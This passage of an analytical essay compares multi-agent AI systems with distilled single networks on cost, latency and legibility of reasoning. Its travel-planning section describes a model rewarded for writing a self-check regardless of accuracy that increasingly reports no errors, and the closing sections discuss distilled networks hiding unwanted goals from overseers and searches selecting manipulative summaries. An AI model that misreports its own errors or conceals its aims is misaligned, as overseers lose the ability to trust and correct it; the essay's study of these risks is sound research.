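Each extra level roughly triples the cost but adds only ten seconds, as long as enough calls can run at once. With model calls, the twenty-round tree from earlier would take under three and a half minutes instead of sixty years, but it would need about 3.1 million calls and cost $63,000 per question.

Developers may not be able to run that many calls at once. If they follow OpenAI's recommendation of three active subagents, the 53 calls take 95 seconds instead of 35.

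The five seconds for the distilled network is also an assumption. If the network writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it takes about 41 seconds, which is longer than the parallel tree takes, though it still costs only 16 cents. Distillation saves the most time when the network has learned to answer without writing much, but readers can then see the least of its reasoning.

### Waiting for the longest path

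Real components don't all take the same time. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, define latency as the longest path through the graph of calls:

T = max over all paths p of Σ t(o), summed over the components o on p.

Here t(o) is the time that component o takes, and a path is a chain in which each component needs the output of the one before. The total cost is the sum of the components' costs, C = Σ c(o). A component that isn't on the longest path adds to the total cost but not to the total time.

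One slow leaf among the 27 can therefore delay the whole answer, and speeding up a single leaf doesn't make the answer arrive sooner. Suppose a leaf usually takes five seconds but has a 5% chance of taking 20. At least one of the 27 would then be slow on about 75% of questions (1 − 0.95²⁷), and those questions would take 50 seconds instead of 35.

Shi and colleagues measured cost and latency on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared their own multi-agent system, LAMaS, with the earlier systems GDesigner, MaAS and AgentDropout.

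| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.5% | $0.29 | 5.4 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 89.9% | $1.86 | 10.6 |
| GDesigner | 93.3% | $1.79 | 32.3 |
| MaAS | 93.4% | $3.15 | 48.1 |
| AgentDropout | 93.1% | $5.38 | 81.2 |
| LAMaS | 93.7% | $0.77 | 11.7 |

Voting cost over six times as much as a direct answer but took only twice as long, presumably because the attempts don't depend on one another. GDesigner cost slightly less than voting and took three times as long. The three earlier multi-agent systems cost 6 to 19 times as much as a direct answer, took 6 to 15 times as long, and were about six percentage points more accurate.

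LAMaS got the same accuracy for less than three times the cost of a direct answer. Its developers trained the orchestrator to favour quick arrangements of calls, and penalised each component according to the longest path through it. In a run that takes 35 seconds, a component whose longest path takes 14 seconds gets 40% of the latency penalty. If accuracy drops below a set minimum, the training gives more weight to correct answers. A small controller monitors each run and can cancel the remaining calls if the answers so far agree.

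Much of the extra time and cost in the earlier systems was therefore probably waste, at least on easy questions like these. But the savings came from training the orchestrator on final scores, time and cost, which is outcome-based in Ought's sense. Cancelling calls also leaves a shorter trace to read.

### When does distillation pay for itself?

If distillation costs F and saves s on each question, it breaks even after F/s questions. In the invented example, s is $1.04, so distillation that costs $1 million breaks even after about 960,000 questions. The $1 million includes the cost of running the tree to produce training examples. At $1.06 each, 200,000 examples would cost $212,000.

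The break-even volume falls steeply as the tree grows, from 12.5 million questions with one level of splitting to about 103,000 with five. For the $63,000 tree, it is 16 questions. The cost of running the distilled network has little effect by comparison. Even if the network were free to run, the three-level example would need about 943,000 questions to break even.

Frequent retraining can matter much more, because the savings from each version have to cover its cost before the next one replaces it. To break even, developers need about 2,600 questions a day if they retrain once a year and 32,000 if they retrain every month. They might have to retrain because the facts have changed or a better base model has come out. In a composed system, they can often replace a single component or switch all the calls to the new model, although they still have to test the result.

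Falling token prices also favour the tree over distillation. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, distillation would have broken even after about 770,000 questions. The November price cut raised that number by a quarter, assuming training didn't become cheaper too.

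Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, makes the same distinction between one-off and repeated costs for AI systems in general. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, approximates the computation that a system uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + UNI,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, U the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens per answer. (Ord writes d for the number of uses, which here already stands for depth.) The first two terms are one-off costs, and the third grows with every question.

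For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests rough values of N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. With these values, the model has used more computation on answers than on pre-training after ten billion answers. Thirty billion is probably closer, because the formula leaves out constant factors and training takes about three times as much computation per token as use does. Either way, Ord notes that commercial frontier systems apparently pass this point.

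A tree of 53 such calls multiplies the third term by 53, which lowers the crossover from ten billion questions to about 190 million. Distillation moves most of this computation into the second term. If distillation takes 1% as much computation as pre-training, it starts to save computation after about 1.9 million questions, which is close to the result in dollars.

Ord's formula also suggests that if developers want the answer to only one question, the model could write trillions of tokens before the cost of using it became significant compared with the cost of training it. External reasoning also lets developers spend a thousand times more on a hard problem than on an easy one, whereas a larger network costs more to run on every problem.

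The assumption that the distilled network costs no more per call than one component may be too generous. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training. By that rule, the tree's 53-fold increase is worth about 16 times as much pre-training. Developers who scale up parameters and data equally would use that much pre-training on a network four times as large, which might cost 8 cents a question. That is still far less than $1.06, but training the network from scratch would cost vastly more than $1 million. The rule is very rough and was not derived from trees of this kind.

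### Cheaper leaves and cached inputs

Developers can use a cheaper model for some calls. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* presents Haiku 5.5 as a cheap subagent for well-defined tasks. For prompts under 100,000 tokens, it costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, one eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2.

If Haiku answers all 27 leaves, they cost less than a cent in total, and the tree costs 53 cents instead of $1.06. This doubles the break-even volume to almost two million questions. If Haiku handles everything except the two calls at the top, the tree costs about 5 cents and the break-even volume rises to over 30 million. At that price there is hardly any reason to distil, provided Haiku can split questions and combine answers well enough. Ought also favoured components that could do only a little hidden work, for safety reasons, so the cheaper tree may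 also be more transparent.

But a lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper answer, so developers should compare models on the cost of a finished step. Franzen describes a coding test on which Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting for nearly the same score.

Caching helps when several calls read the same text, because the provider stores the processed text and later calls can reuse it at a discount. For Fable 5.2, storing text for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, slightly more than reading it normally, but each later read costs $0.20 per million. In the invented example, input accounts for a fifth of the cost, so caching could save at most that much.

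It matters more in the iron recipe, where three checks read each of 40 papers. If each paper is 10,000 tokens long, Fable 5.2 reads 1.2 million tokens for $9.60. With caching, the first check stores the paper and the other two reuse it, which cuts the cost to $4.16. But Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* warns that workers that start afresh may each pay the storage price. If all three checks did, reading the papers would cost $12, more than without caching.

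Here is what the 120 checks would cost in total if each verdict takes 400 tokens:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| 120 checks with Fable 5.2 | $11.52 |
| 120 checks with Fable 5.2 and caching | $6.08 |
| One Fable 5.2 call that reads all 40 papers | $3.22 |
| One Haiku 5.5 call that reads all 40 papers | $0.20 |
| 120 checks with Haiku 5.5 | $0.14 |

Caching reduces the cost of the external version from 53 times that of one call to about twice. Distillation can't reduce it much further, because a distilled network would still have to read the papers unless it answered from memory. With Haiku, the separate checks are cheaper than one call, since Anthropic charges five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens. A final Fable 5.2 call that reads all 120 verdicts and writes a summary would add about 40 cents.

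Anthropic also offers batch processing at half price for work that can wait. The discount applies equally to both designs, so the tree would still cost 53 times as much as the distilled network. The tree would also need seven batches in sequence, since each round depends on the answers from the one before.

### How many more tokens do real systems use?

The most quoted measurement, from Anthropic's description of its multi-agent research system, is that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many (quoted by Willison, June 2025). These figures compare different tasks as well as different systems, since an ordinary chat may be a request to reword an email, while people give the research system long searches. Dividing 15 by 4 suggests that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although their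 tasks probably differed too.

*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens are used to give several agents the same context, pass messages between them and write summaries at each handoff. This is a better comparison than the invented example, where the factor is 53 because the alternative is one short call. A single agent also works through many steps, so it already uses far more tokens than one short call.

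Anthropic's system cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running work in parallel. The lead agent launched three to five subagents at once, and each subagent used several tools at once. That is close to the 87% reduction in the example, from 265 seconds to 35. Both reductions are relative to doing the same work in series, not to using a distilled network.

A strong model that delegates work to a cheaper one can cost less than a strong model working alone. Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding tool, reports figures it attributes to Anthropic for BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. In those figures, Fable 5 scored 90.8% at $40.56 per problem when working alone, and 86.8% at $18.53 when Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did the delegated work. Each problem involved reading about 31 million tokens. On an easier set with about 370,000 tokens of reading per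 problem, an Anthropic engineer found that delegation raised the cost by 60% without improving the results.

The size of the task can explain both results, because a handoff costs about the same however much work it delegates. Suppose Fable 5.2 writes a 2,000-token brief for Haiku 5.5 and reads a 2,000-token report in return. At current prices, this costs nearly 10 cents. Having Haiku read in Fable's place saves about $7.90 per million tokens, so the handoff saves money overall only if Haiku reads more than about 12,300 tokens. A component that checks a long paper can easily read more than that, but one that works out the size of a kangaroo's pouch won't.

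Adding more agents also raises the cost. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave teams of between one and 32 agents the same web development tasks. Developers pay for the total number of tokens, which kept rising as the team grew. The average per agent was lowest with about eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum. They also tested a more structured team, in which most communication went through a coordinator. It used about as many tokens as other designs but took longer, probably because the coordinator added steps to the longest chain of dependent steps.

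Kim and colleagues' results on coordination overhead support the same conclusion, and in October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents can reduce both cost and latency. None of these results measures the cost of making reasoning legible, because the teams' designers were mostly trying to get better answers. A system that people could audit might cost more, since it would also need readable messages and a person or model to check them.

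### Where the penalty is small and where it is prohibitive

External reasoning is easiest to afford when questions are rare and the answers are valuable. A team that asks 1,000 questions a year would pay $1,060 for the example tree, and distillation would take over 900 years to pay for itself. For a systematic review, several hundred dollars would be small compared with the researchers' salaries. The wait also matters little, because researchers don't expect a review within seconds. Shi and colleagues note that advanced agent systems already take 10 to 60 minutes on tasks such as autonomous research.

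The penalty is also small when most of the cost comes from reading, as with the 40 papers, or when small models can do most of the steps. External reasoning also suits tasks whose rules change every few weeks, because a distilled network might be out of date before its savings covered the cost of training it.

External reasoning becomes too expensive when a service handles a huge number of questions that are each worth very little. At ten million questions a day, the example tree costs $10.6 million a day, compared with $200,000 for the distilled network. The savings would cover the network's $1 million cost in under two and a half hours. The developers could keep most of those savings and still send one question in a hundred to the tree, at an average of about 3 cents per question. They would need a reliable way to pick the right questions to send.

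In live conversation, latency is a bigger problem than cost. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. This could cut the example tree's time from 35 seconds to 14 and would raise its cost to $2.12, but that is still far too long a pause for a voice assistant. Running more calls in parallel wouldn't help, because the seven calls on the longest path must run one after another.

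Delays also add up when an agent has to finish one action before choosing the next. Running the tree before each of 500 actions takes nearly five hours for the decisions alone, compared with about 42 minutes for the distilled network. For a robot that has to react several times a second, even one five-second call is too slow.

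## What survives when a composed system is trained into one network?

Developers who find the 53-call tree too expensive and want to replace it with one network must choose what to train that network on. They can use only the top-level questions and final answers, or also include the steps in between. This choice affects which parts of the original system they keep.

### Answers or traces

Let x be the question, z the trace and y the final answer. In answer distillation, which Christiano's scheme uses, developers train the network to increase log p(y | x), so it learns to go straight from question to answer. In trace distillation, they train it to increase log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z), so it learns to write a trace like the original and then an answer that follows from it.

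Suppose developers distil the traces of the iron recipe into one network. The network might still write 120 verdicts in the same format, and a reader might not be able to tell its output from the recipe's. But in the recipe, the call that checks paper 17 for bias receives only that paper and that criterion. The network's context also contains the person's hopes for the tablets, the other 39 papers and every verdict so far, and any of these can affect its verdict. The network could also skip from paper 17 to paper 30, because no program requires the verdicts in between.

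In tests by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a model that wrote and answered its sub-questions in one context relied on them only a little over half as much, by the truncation measure, as it did with separate contexts. The researchers prompted the model to work this way rather than training it on traces, so a distilled network could do better or worse.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much strength answer distillation can lose, because the same network can play with or without the search that taught it. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. The search starts from these figures and runs many simulations (1,600 per move in one training run). Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, which the network evaluates, and then updates the average evaluation of each move that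 led there. Moves the search tries more often get a higher search probability π.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to minimise

(w − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large weights. Here w is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and the sum covers all moves. If the search gives a move 70% and the network gave it 20%, training pushes the network's figure towards 70%. The network never receives the lines of play that made the search prefer the move.

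With five seconds of search per move, the finished program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins 75% of games, or odds of three to one. If the odds triple with every 200 points, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 120,000 to one, though the scale shouldn't be taken that literally over so large a gap.

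Still, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 and used search on 176 graphics processors. Distillation had produced a network nearly as strong that chose each move in a single pass, without search. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, training levelled off when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain the remaining gap.

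Some of that gap probably consists of things that are easy to work out step by step but hard to see at once. In Go, a "ladder" is a long series of forced moves in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

Playing without search also removes the record of which moves were explored. The search stores how often it tried each move and how good the resulting positions looked on average, so a reader can see that it explored a promising move but rejected it. The network alone gives only a probability for each move.

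In his essay, Ord suggests trying the same loop on language models. Developers would let a model reason at length, train a successor to give the same final answers without writing out the reasoning, and repeat. Each round would deliberately remove the text that supervisors read. Ord wasn't sure this would work, because progress might stop early or each round might need a much larger network.

### Distilling a debate

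Trace distillation has had more direct tests. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distills a debate among five agents into one model. The agents, all running the same language model, first solve a problem independently. They then read one another's reasoning and revise their own until they agree, for up to three rounds.

To select traces, another model compares each agent's final answer with the known correct one and discards the agents that got it wrong. Luo and colleagues prioritized traces in which an agent made a mistake and fixed it after criticism, so the student would learn to correct itself. They also had a model pick out correct solutions that took different routes. This left about two million traces for 342,000 questions.

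They trained student models on this material in three ways:

- **Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning.** The student learns to reproduce a successful trace and its answer.
- **Data augmentation.** The student learns from up to three different correct traces for each problem.
- **Process-aware distillation.** A separate reward model learns to score individual steps, with higher scores for steps that fit the debate's consensus. The student then attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above average.

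In process-aware distillation, the training signal for an attempt is A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their signals are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The method rewards steps as well as results, but one network writes all the steps in one context.

On average, the distilled models did 4.8% better than a single agent without the training, and slightly worse than the full debate. The gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of question a model had trained on and only 1–3% on other kinds. A developer who distils a system for one task therefore shouldn't expect the network to learn a general method of debating with itself.

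Luo and colleagues also trained students on correct answers alone, which allows a direct comparison. The table averages the results of five student models, each trained and tested on the same kind of question. A 32-billion-parameter model generated the debates.

| What the student learned from | School mathematics | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.1% | 48.1% |
| Answers only | 59.8% | 53.8% |
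| Traces (reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning) | 66.9% | 48.7% |
| Several traces per problem (data augmentation) | 70.1% | 47.9% |
| Scored steps (process-aware distillation) | 68.4% | 50.7% |

Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse at mathematics. It may have taught them to answer immediately, and a small model can't do much arithmetic without writing it down. But on the medical questions, training on answers alone gave the best average. Those questions depend more on remembering facts, and writing out a debate about a fact doesn't help a model that hasn't learned it. Process-aware distillation was the only method that improved all five students on both kinds of question.

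Even developers who don't care about oversight have a reason to keep the steps for mathematics, because the steps improve accuracy. They have no such reason for tasks that mostly need recall, so they may as well train on answers alone.

It is less clear how much the debate itself contributed. When five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model debated and another copy learned from them, the best method raised the student's mathematics score from 88.2% to 88.4% and its medical score from 59.7% to 59.8%. With the larger model as teacher, the same student reached 89.1% and 63.1%. Much of the benefit may come from learning from a bigger model, although a student that already scores 88% has little room to improve.

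Luo and colleagues also had another language model grade the students' reasoning. With process-aware distillation, the grade for checking intermediate results rose from 2.4 to 4.1, and the grade for coherence rose from 1.9 to 4.0. These grades measure legibility, not whether the written steps determined the answer. Establishing that would require something like the truncation and added-mistake tests.

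One example is a problem about coloured eggs whose answer is 27. In the debate, five agents each reached 27, and a reader could see that they agreed. The distilled model solved the problem once and then added a note that its reasoning was correct. That note is much weaker evidence than four other agents reaching the same number, because it comes from the same model in the same context as the solution. The agents weren't fully independent either, since they shared a model and read one another's work after the first round.

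Process-aware distillation took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning took six hours on one. Even with the cost of running the debates included, a small model like this could break even after far fewer questions than in the invented million-dollar example.

### When the judges become a paragraph

*AgentArk*'s students performed slightly worse than their teachers. But a student can outperform its teacher if developers continue training it on results, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did for travel planning in *IMAGINE*. The task is to plan a multi-day trip that meets a budget, the traveller's other requirements and common-sense constraints, such as not booking a restaurant in the wrong city.

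Zhang and colleagues' composed system had four components. A large reasoning model wrote a plan, and two judges independently checked its reasoning for errors. If either judge found one, another model explained the mistakes and wrote a corrected plan. The researchers then joined these outputs into a single text, with the original reasoning first and a passage labelled as reflection after it. If the judges had found no errors, the reflection was just a statement to that effect.

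They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,150 of these texts, and then used end-to-end reinforcement learning on 225 travel requests.

| System | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 5.9% |
| Large reasoning model alone | 40.0% |
| Composed system | 45.8% |
| Small model after training on traces | 38.6% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 82.7% |

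Imitating the traces brought the small model most of the way to the composed system's performance, and training on outcomes then raised it far above that level. This is impressive as evidence about capability, and it also shows that one network can be much easier to improve than a group of separate models.

The role of the reflection passage changed, however. In the composed system, when a judge reported an error, the plan went to another model. In the single network, the planner wrote the reflection about its own plan. The reward had three parts: the share of common-sense constraints that the plan met, the share of the traveller's requirements that it met, and 0.5 for including a reflection (or −0.5 for leaving it out). A simple text search checked whether the reflection was there, so this part of the reward did not depend on whether it was right.

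As training went on, more of the model's reflections reported no errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that the plans were also improving, so some of this increase would be expected from an accurate checker. But they plotted how often the model reported no errors, not how often those reports were correct. If the model eventually reported no errors every time, it would be wrong about the 17.3% of plans that still failed, and a reader would learn nothing from the reflections. A developer could test whether the reports are correct by comparing them with the constraint checker's results.

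### Merging agents without training

Developers can also move a composed system into one context without changing any weights, by putting all the agents' instructions in a single prompt. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls this compilation. In Li's original system for mathematics problems, one agent broke down the problem, a second solved it and a third verified the solution. The merged version does all three jobs in one call, with a labelled section for each.

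Across three benchmarks, merging reduced token use by 54% and latency by 50% on average. Most of the saving comes from not resending the task and earlier results to every agent. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on the mathematics problems and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts, perhaps because the model had all the information in one place. Accuracy on the coding benchmark stayed at 100%, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax.

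The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with only three or four agents on easy benchmarks. They show that some composed systems waste a lot of communication, but they can't show that a merged prompt would match separate agents on work where a verifier regularly finds serious mistakes.

Li counts a merger as faithful if the merged system gives every possible answer with the same probability as the original, and sets three conditions for this. The agents' messages must fit into a sequence without losing information. Each agent must work only from the shared history, with no private state. All the agents must also run on the same underlying model. A pipeline meets these conditions, as does a writer who goes back and forth with a critic, but several common designs don't:

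- **Debate.** The debaters are supposed to have opposing aims. In a merged prompt, one model writes both sides, and it can soften the opposition to fit the conclusion it already favours.
- **Independent sampling.** Suppose three separate attempts are each right 80% of the time and the system takes a majority vote. If their errors are independent and a question has only two possible answers, the vote is right about 90% of the time. In one context, the later attempts can copy the first, and in the worst case the vote is right only 80% of the time.
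- **Private information.** If one agent holds information that another shouldn't have, merging their prompts puts it in front of both.

Ought's tree is also meant to provide isolation. A merged prompt could tell the model to ignore the user's wishes while it checks a paper for bias, but nothing would enforce that instruction. Li's definition compares only final answers, so it wouldn't necessarily detect the loss of isolation. A merged system could produce the same recommendations about iron, but readers would have no assurance about what influenced each verdict.

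*AgentArk* puts a debate into one model without contradicting Li, because Luo and colleagues changed the student's weights and accepted slightly lower accuracy than the debate, whereas Li wanted identical behaviour from the same weights. Training can teach a model to imitate the results of separate agents even where a prompt can't reproduce their separation.

Larger mergers also make it harder to pick the right instructions for each task. Ordinary code can make this choice in a composed system, but a merged model has to make it itself. Li tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with sets of artificial skills, each with a description and instructions. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18–30%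 when half of the 20 were near-duplicates of the others. Newer models may handle longer lists, and Li found that sorting skills into categories helped. But keeping the components separate avoids this source of error if a program already determines which one runs next.

### Distilling one branch at a time

Developers can also distil only some branches of a tree, as in Ought's search engine example. If one small network judged whether a page's author was an expert in the field, readers would still see its answer, but not how it reached that answer.

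The 53-call tree shows what this could save. It contains 40 questions, including the original. The table assumes that each distilled network answers as well as the branch it replaces, and that a call to it costs two cents, like any other call.

| What developers distil | Calls | Cost | Time in parallel | Questions left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53 | $1.06 | 35 seconds | 40 |
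| Each of the nine lowest branches | 17 | $0.34 | 25 seconds | 13 |
| Each of the three main branches | 5 | $0.10 | 15 seconds | 4 |
| The whole tree | 1 | $0.02 | 5 seconds | 1 |

Distilling only the lowest branches removes about two thirds of the cost and keeps the top three levels of the record. The boundaries between the remaining components also survive, so one branch still can't read another's inputs. Each distilled branch handles a limited task, so it is easier to test than a network that replaces the whole system.

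Operators could also keep the original branches and run one whenever they doubt a network's answer. For one of the lowest branches, this would take five calls and cost ten cents. If the two answers differ, at least one is flawed. If they agree, the operators have a readable argument for the answer, but this new argument is not a record of how the network reached it.

Where developers put the opaque part in the process also matters. Ought describes a business adviser that imitates decisions a person would approve in advance, but uses a black-box predictor to choose between options that look equally good. Managers can read and veto the options, but they can't see why the predictor chose one of them. If the predictor has learned to exploit a flawed measure of success, it can do so only among options that people already consider acceptable.

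### Distilling the skill of splitting

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated breaking a problem into sub-questions from solving it, and tried to distil each skill into a smaller model. Decomposition was distilled successfully and generalised to other tasks, datasets and solver models. Solving was harder to distil without losing performance, and the distilled solvers struggled to generalise.

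They had expected this, because solving requires a lot of knowledge about the subject, while decomposing mainly requires general strategies. For example, a small model that has learned little about iron might still suggest checking the dose, the patients and the side effects, because those checks apply to almost any medicine. Some decompositions may still be hard to find. The small model learned from examples that a large model produced, so if the large model can't split a problem well, the small one has nothing useful to imitate.

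Wu and colleagues recommend combining a small distilled decomposer with a large solver. The sub-questions still pass between two models as text, so operators can store them and notice if one is missing. But operators lose any record of the larger model's reasons for splitting the problem that way. This seems a fairly good trade for oversight, since a reader can judge a list of sub-questions without knowing where it came from.

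Replacing the decomposer may be less worthwhile as a way to save money. In the example tree, only 13 of the 53 calls split questions, and the other 40 answer the leaves and combine the results. Even if the 13 calls were free, the tree's cost would only fall from $1.06 to $0.80. In a system with a single split and a short solution, the decomposer would account for more of the cost, so replacing it would save more.

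### Reusing steps instead of training on them

A system can also avoid repeating work by storing a component's result and reusing it when an identical task comes up, which programmers call memoization. In the iron recipe, whether a paper reports a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable don't depend on who is asking. The system could save those 80 verdicts and reuse them for the next question about the same papers. It would still have to repeat the 40 checks of whether each paper is relevant to the person asking.

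Unlike distillation, storing verdicts for reuse keeps the whole record. You can trace a reused verdict to the call that first produced it and see the input and explanation. But a mistake in a stored verdict will affect every later answer that uses it, so checking matters most for the verdicts that are reused most often.

In formal tasks, exact reuse can handle surprisingly many new cases, though it sounds too limited to replace a trained network. Ought's *progress update* (2018) describes a system that learned to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made entirely of functions. A person first worked through two examples: one applied a function that returns its input unchanged, and the other used a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. The system could then evaluate every later expression automatically, including ones for raising numbers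 to powers and ones that never finish.

This probably worked because Ought's pointers hide the parts of an expression that a step doesn't need, so two steps can look identical even when the full expressions are very different. A developer then displayed the learned behaviour as code and checked that it was correct, which nobody can do with the weights of a distilled network. But judgements about medical evidence don't follow a few exact rules as the lambda calculus does. Two trials with the same design can deserve different verdicts because of a detail in a footnote, so a system that hid the footnote to make the steps match would get one of them wrong.

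### Keeping the roles and shrinking the model

*Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that Capital One, a US bank, uses in a chatbot for car buyers. Five agents handle each request. The first works out what the customer wants, the second makes a plan, the third evaluates the plan and can send it back if it is bad, the fourth carries it out, and the fifth explains the result. All five use the same model with different contexts and tools.

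The company kept this arrangement and distilled only the model. It simulated 7,172 conversations with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and recorded every prompt and output inside the system, which produced almost 500,000 training examples. A stronger model corrected the teacher's outputs. The student, with about 10 billion parameters, learned each agent's individual steps from the corrected outputs, then learned to prefer good outputs to bad ones from 10,000 comparisons. Staff wrote 1,000 of these comparisons to cover mistakes the stronger model had missed.

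The smaller model handled 2.33 times as many requests per second as its teacher, and 4.48 times as many after the company further improved how it ran the model. The time within which 90% of requests finished fell from 3.9 seconds to 1.7, and then to 0.9. The smaller model also did better than its teacher at understanding customers and planning, and passed all 120 scenarios in a stress test. These results come from one company's narrow application, but they show that distillation doesn't have to remove the boundaries between components. Operators can still store the customer's request, the plan, the evaluator's objections and the final explanation separately.

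The developers also wanted to change the agents' instructions later without retraining the student model. Updating all its weights made it worse at following new instructions, so they trained a small set of additional weights instead. A network trained to perform the whole workflow would probably be even harder to change by editing instructions, because the planner and evaluator would no longer have separate instructions.

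Because of cost, the company still didn't run the full process on every plan. Most plans were simple, so it used the language model evaluator only when a plan's complexity exceeded a threshold, and fixed rules checked the rest. Those rules are easy to inspect, but they can catch only the problems that someone anticipated.

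## Does keeping the parts separate stop the whole from acting as an agent?

Distillation makes the reasoning harder to read, and it may also produce a network with goals that nobody chose. Safety researchers worry most about networks that become agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome and look for another way when something blocks them. The main safety argument for skipping distillation is that developers who keep the parts separate never train a distilled network that could become an agent.

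Even if a distilled network matches its tree on every training question, we can't tell from that alone why it gives those answers or what it will do with other questions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines when a trained model will itself be an optimiser (a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective) and how its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

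Suppose a distilled network recommends iron tablets whenever the tree would. It may have learned to weigh trials as the tree does, or it may have learned to give whatever answer its overseers expect while they can still correct it. Both networks would score the same in training, because their answers differ only on questions outside the training set.

Christiano's scheme repeats this risk in every round. If each round had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of producing a network with an unwanted goal, twenty rounds would have a 33% chance of producing at least one. That network would then help answer the questions used to train its successor. A composed system avoids these training runs, so this part of the argument seems right. But unwanted goals can also get into a system without distillation.

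### The components have goals of their own

Ought's 2018 tree used people as its components, but the components are now language models. Developers have often trained these models with reinforcement learning to get results, which is the kind of training Ought distrusted. If a model already has an unwanted goal, each of the 53 calls in a tree runs that same model.

Isolating the calls limits what each one can do, since separate calls can't agree on a plan. But copies of one model can favor the same outcome without communicating. If training has biased the model towards supplement makers, that bias can slant all 120 verdicts on the iron papers, and a vote among the copies won't help because they share it.

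Weaker components are safer in this respect. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) calls a model "trusted" if people are confident that it isn't strategically hiding misalignment (goals its developers wouldn't want) from audits. Usually they are confident because the model seems too weak to hide it. A small model that checks papers could well qualify, but the model that splits the question and writes the final advice is more likely to be too strong to qualify.

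### An aim that no component holds

An early critic of Christiano's scheme imagined good people operating the parts of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with nobody able to see the whole. Their goodness doesn't carry over to what the machine computes, because they can't object to a plan they don't understand. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, but argued that systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them in ways that added capability without adding harmful optimisation. Whether anyone can do this for hard problems depends largely on how far thinking can be split up.

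Something much simpler than a Turing machine can have such an aim. Suppose a developer puts the iron recipe in a loop that runs every morning, with instructions to keep someone's iron level normal. One call reads the latest blood test, a second compares it with a saved plan, and a third orders tablets. If the pharmacy has run out, the planning call finds another pharmacy. If the person stops taking the tablets, it drafts a more persuasive reminder. Each call does a small, sensible job and retains no information from the day before, but an outside observer would still say that the system is trying to keep the person's iron level up.

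In this example, the aim is in the saved plan and the loop, where the developer can read and delete it. That is an advantage over a distilled network, whose aims would be somewhere in its weights.

### Harmful searches inside a tree

A tree that only answers questions can still run a search that nobody would endorse. Suppose it looks for the summary of the iron trials that a reader would find most convincing, by generating many drafts and keeping the one with the highest rating. If one draft in 10,000 persuades people through a trick they don't notice, a search through ten drafts has a 0.1% chance of including such a draft. A search through 100,000 drafts almost certainly includes several, and it favors them because it selects for the same persuasiveness that makes them dangerous.

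Christiano worried about this kind of optimisation pressure within HCH. He later wrote that HCH has to learn from data about as well as ordinary machine learning does, partly so that it stays stable and aligned despite optimisation inside the tree. Presumably, if the tree's ordinary reasoning is weaker than the searches it runs, its members can't judge what the searches return.

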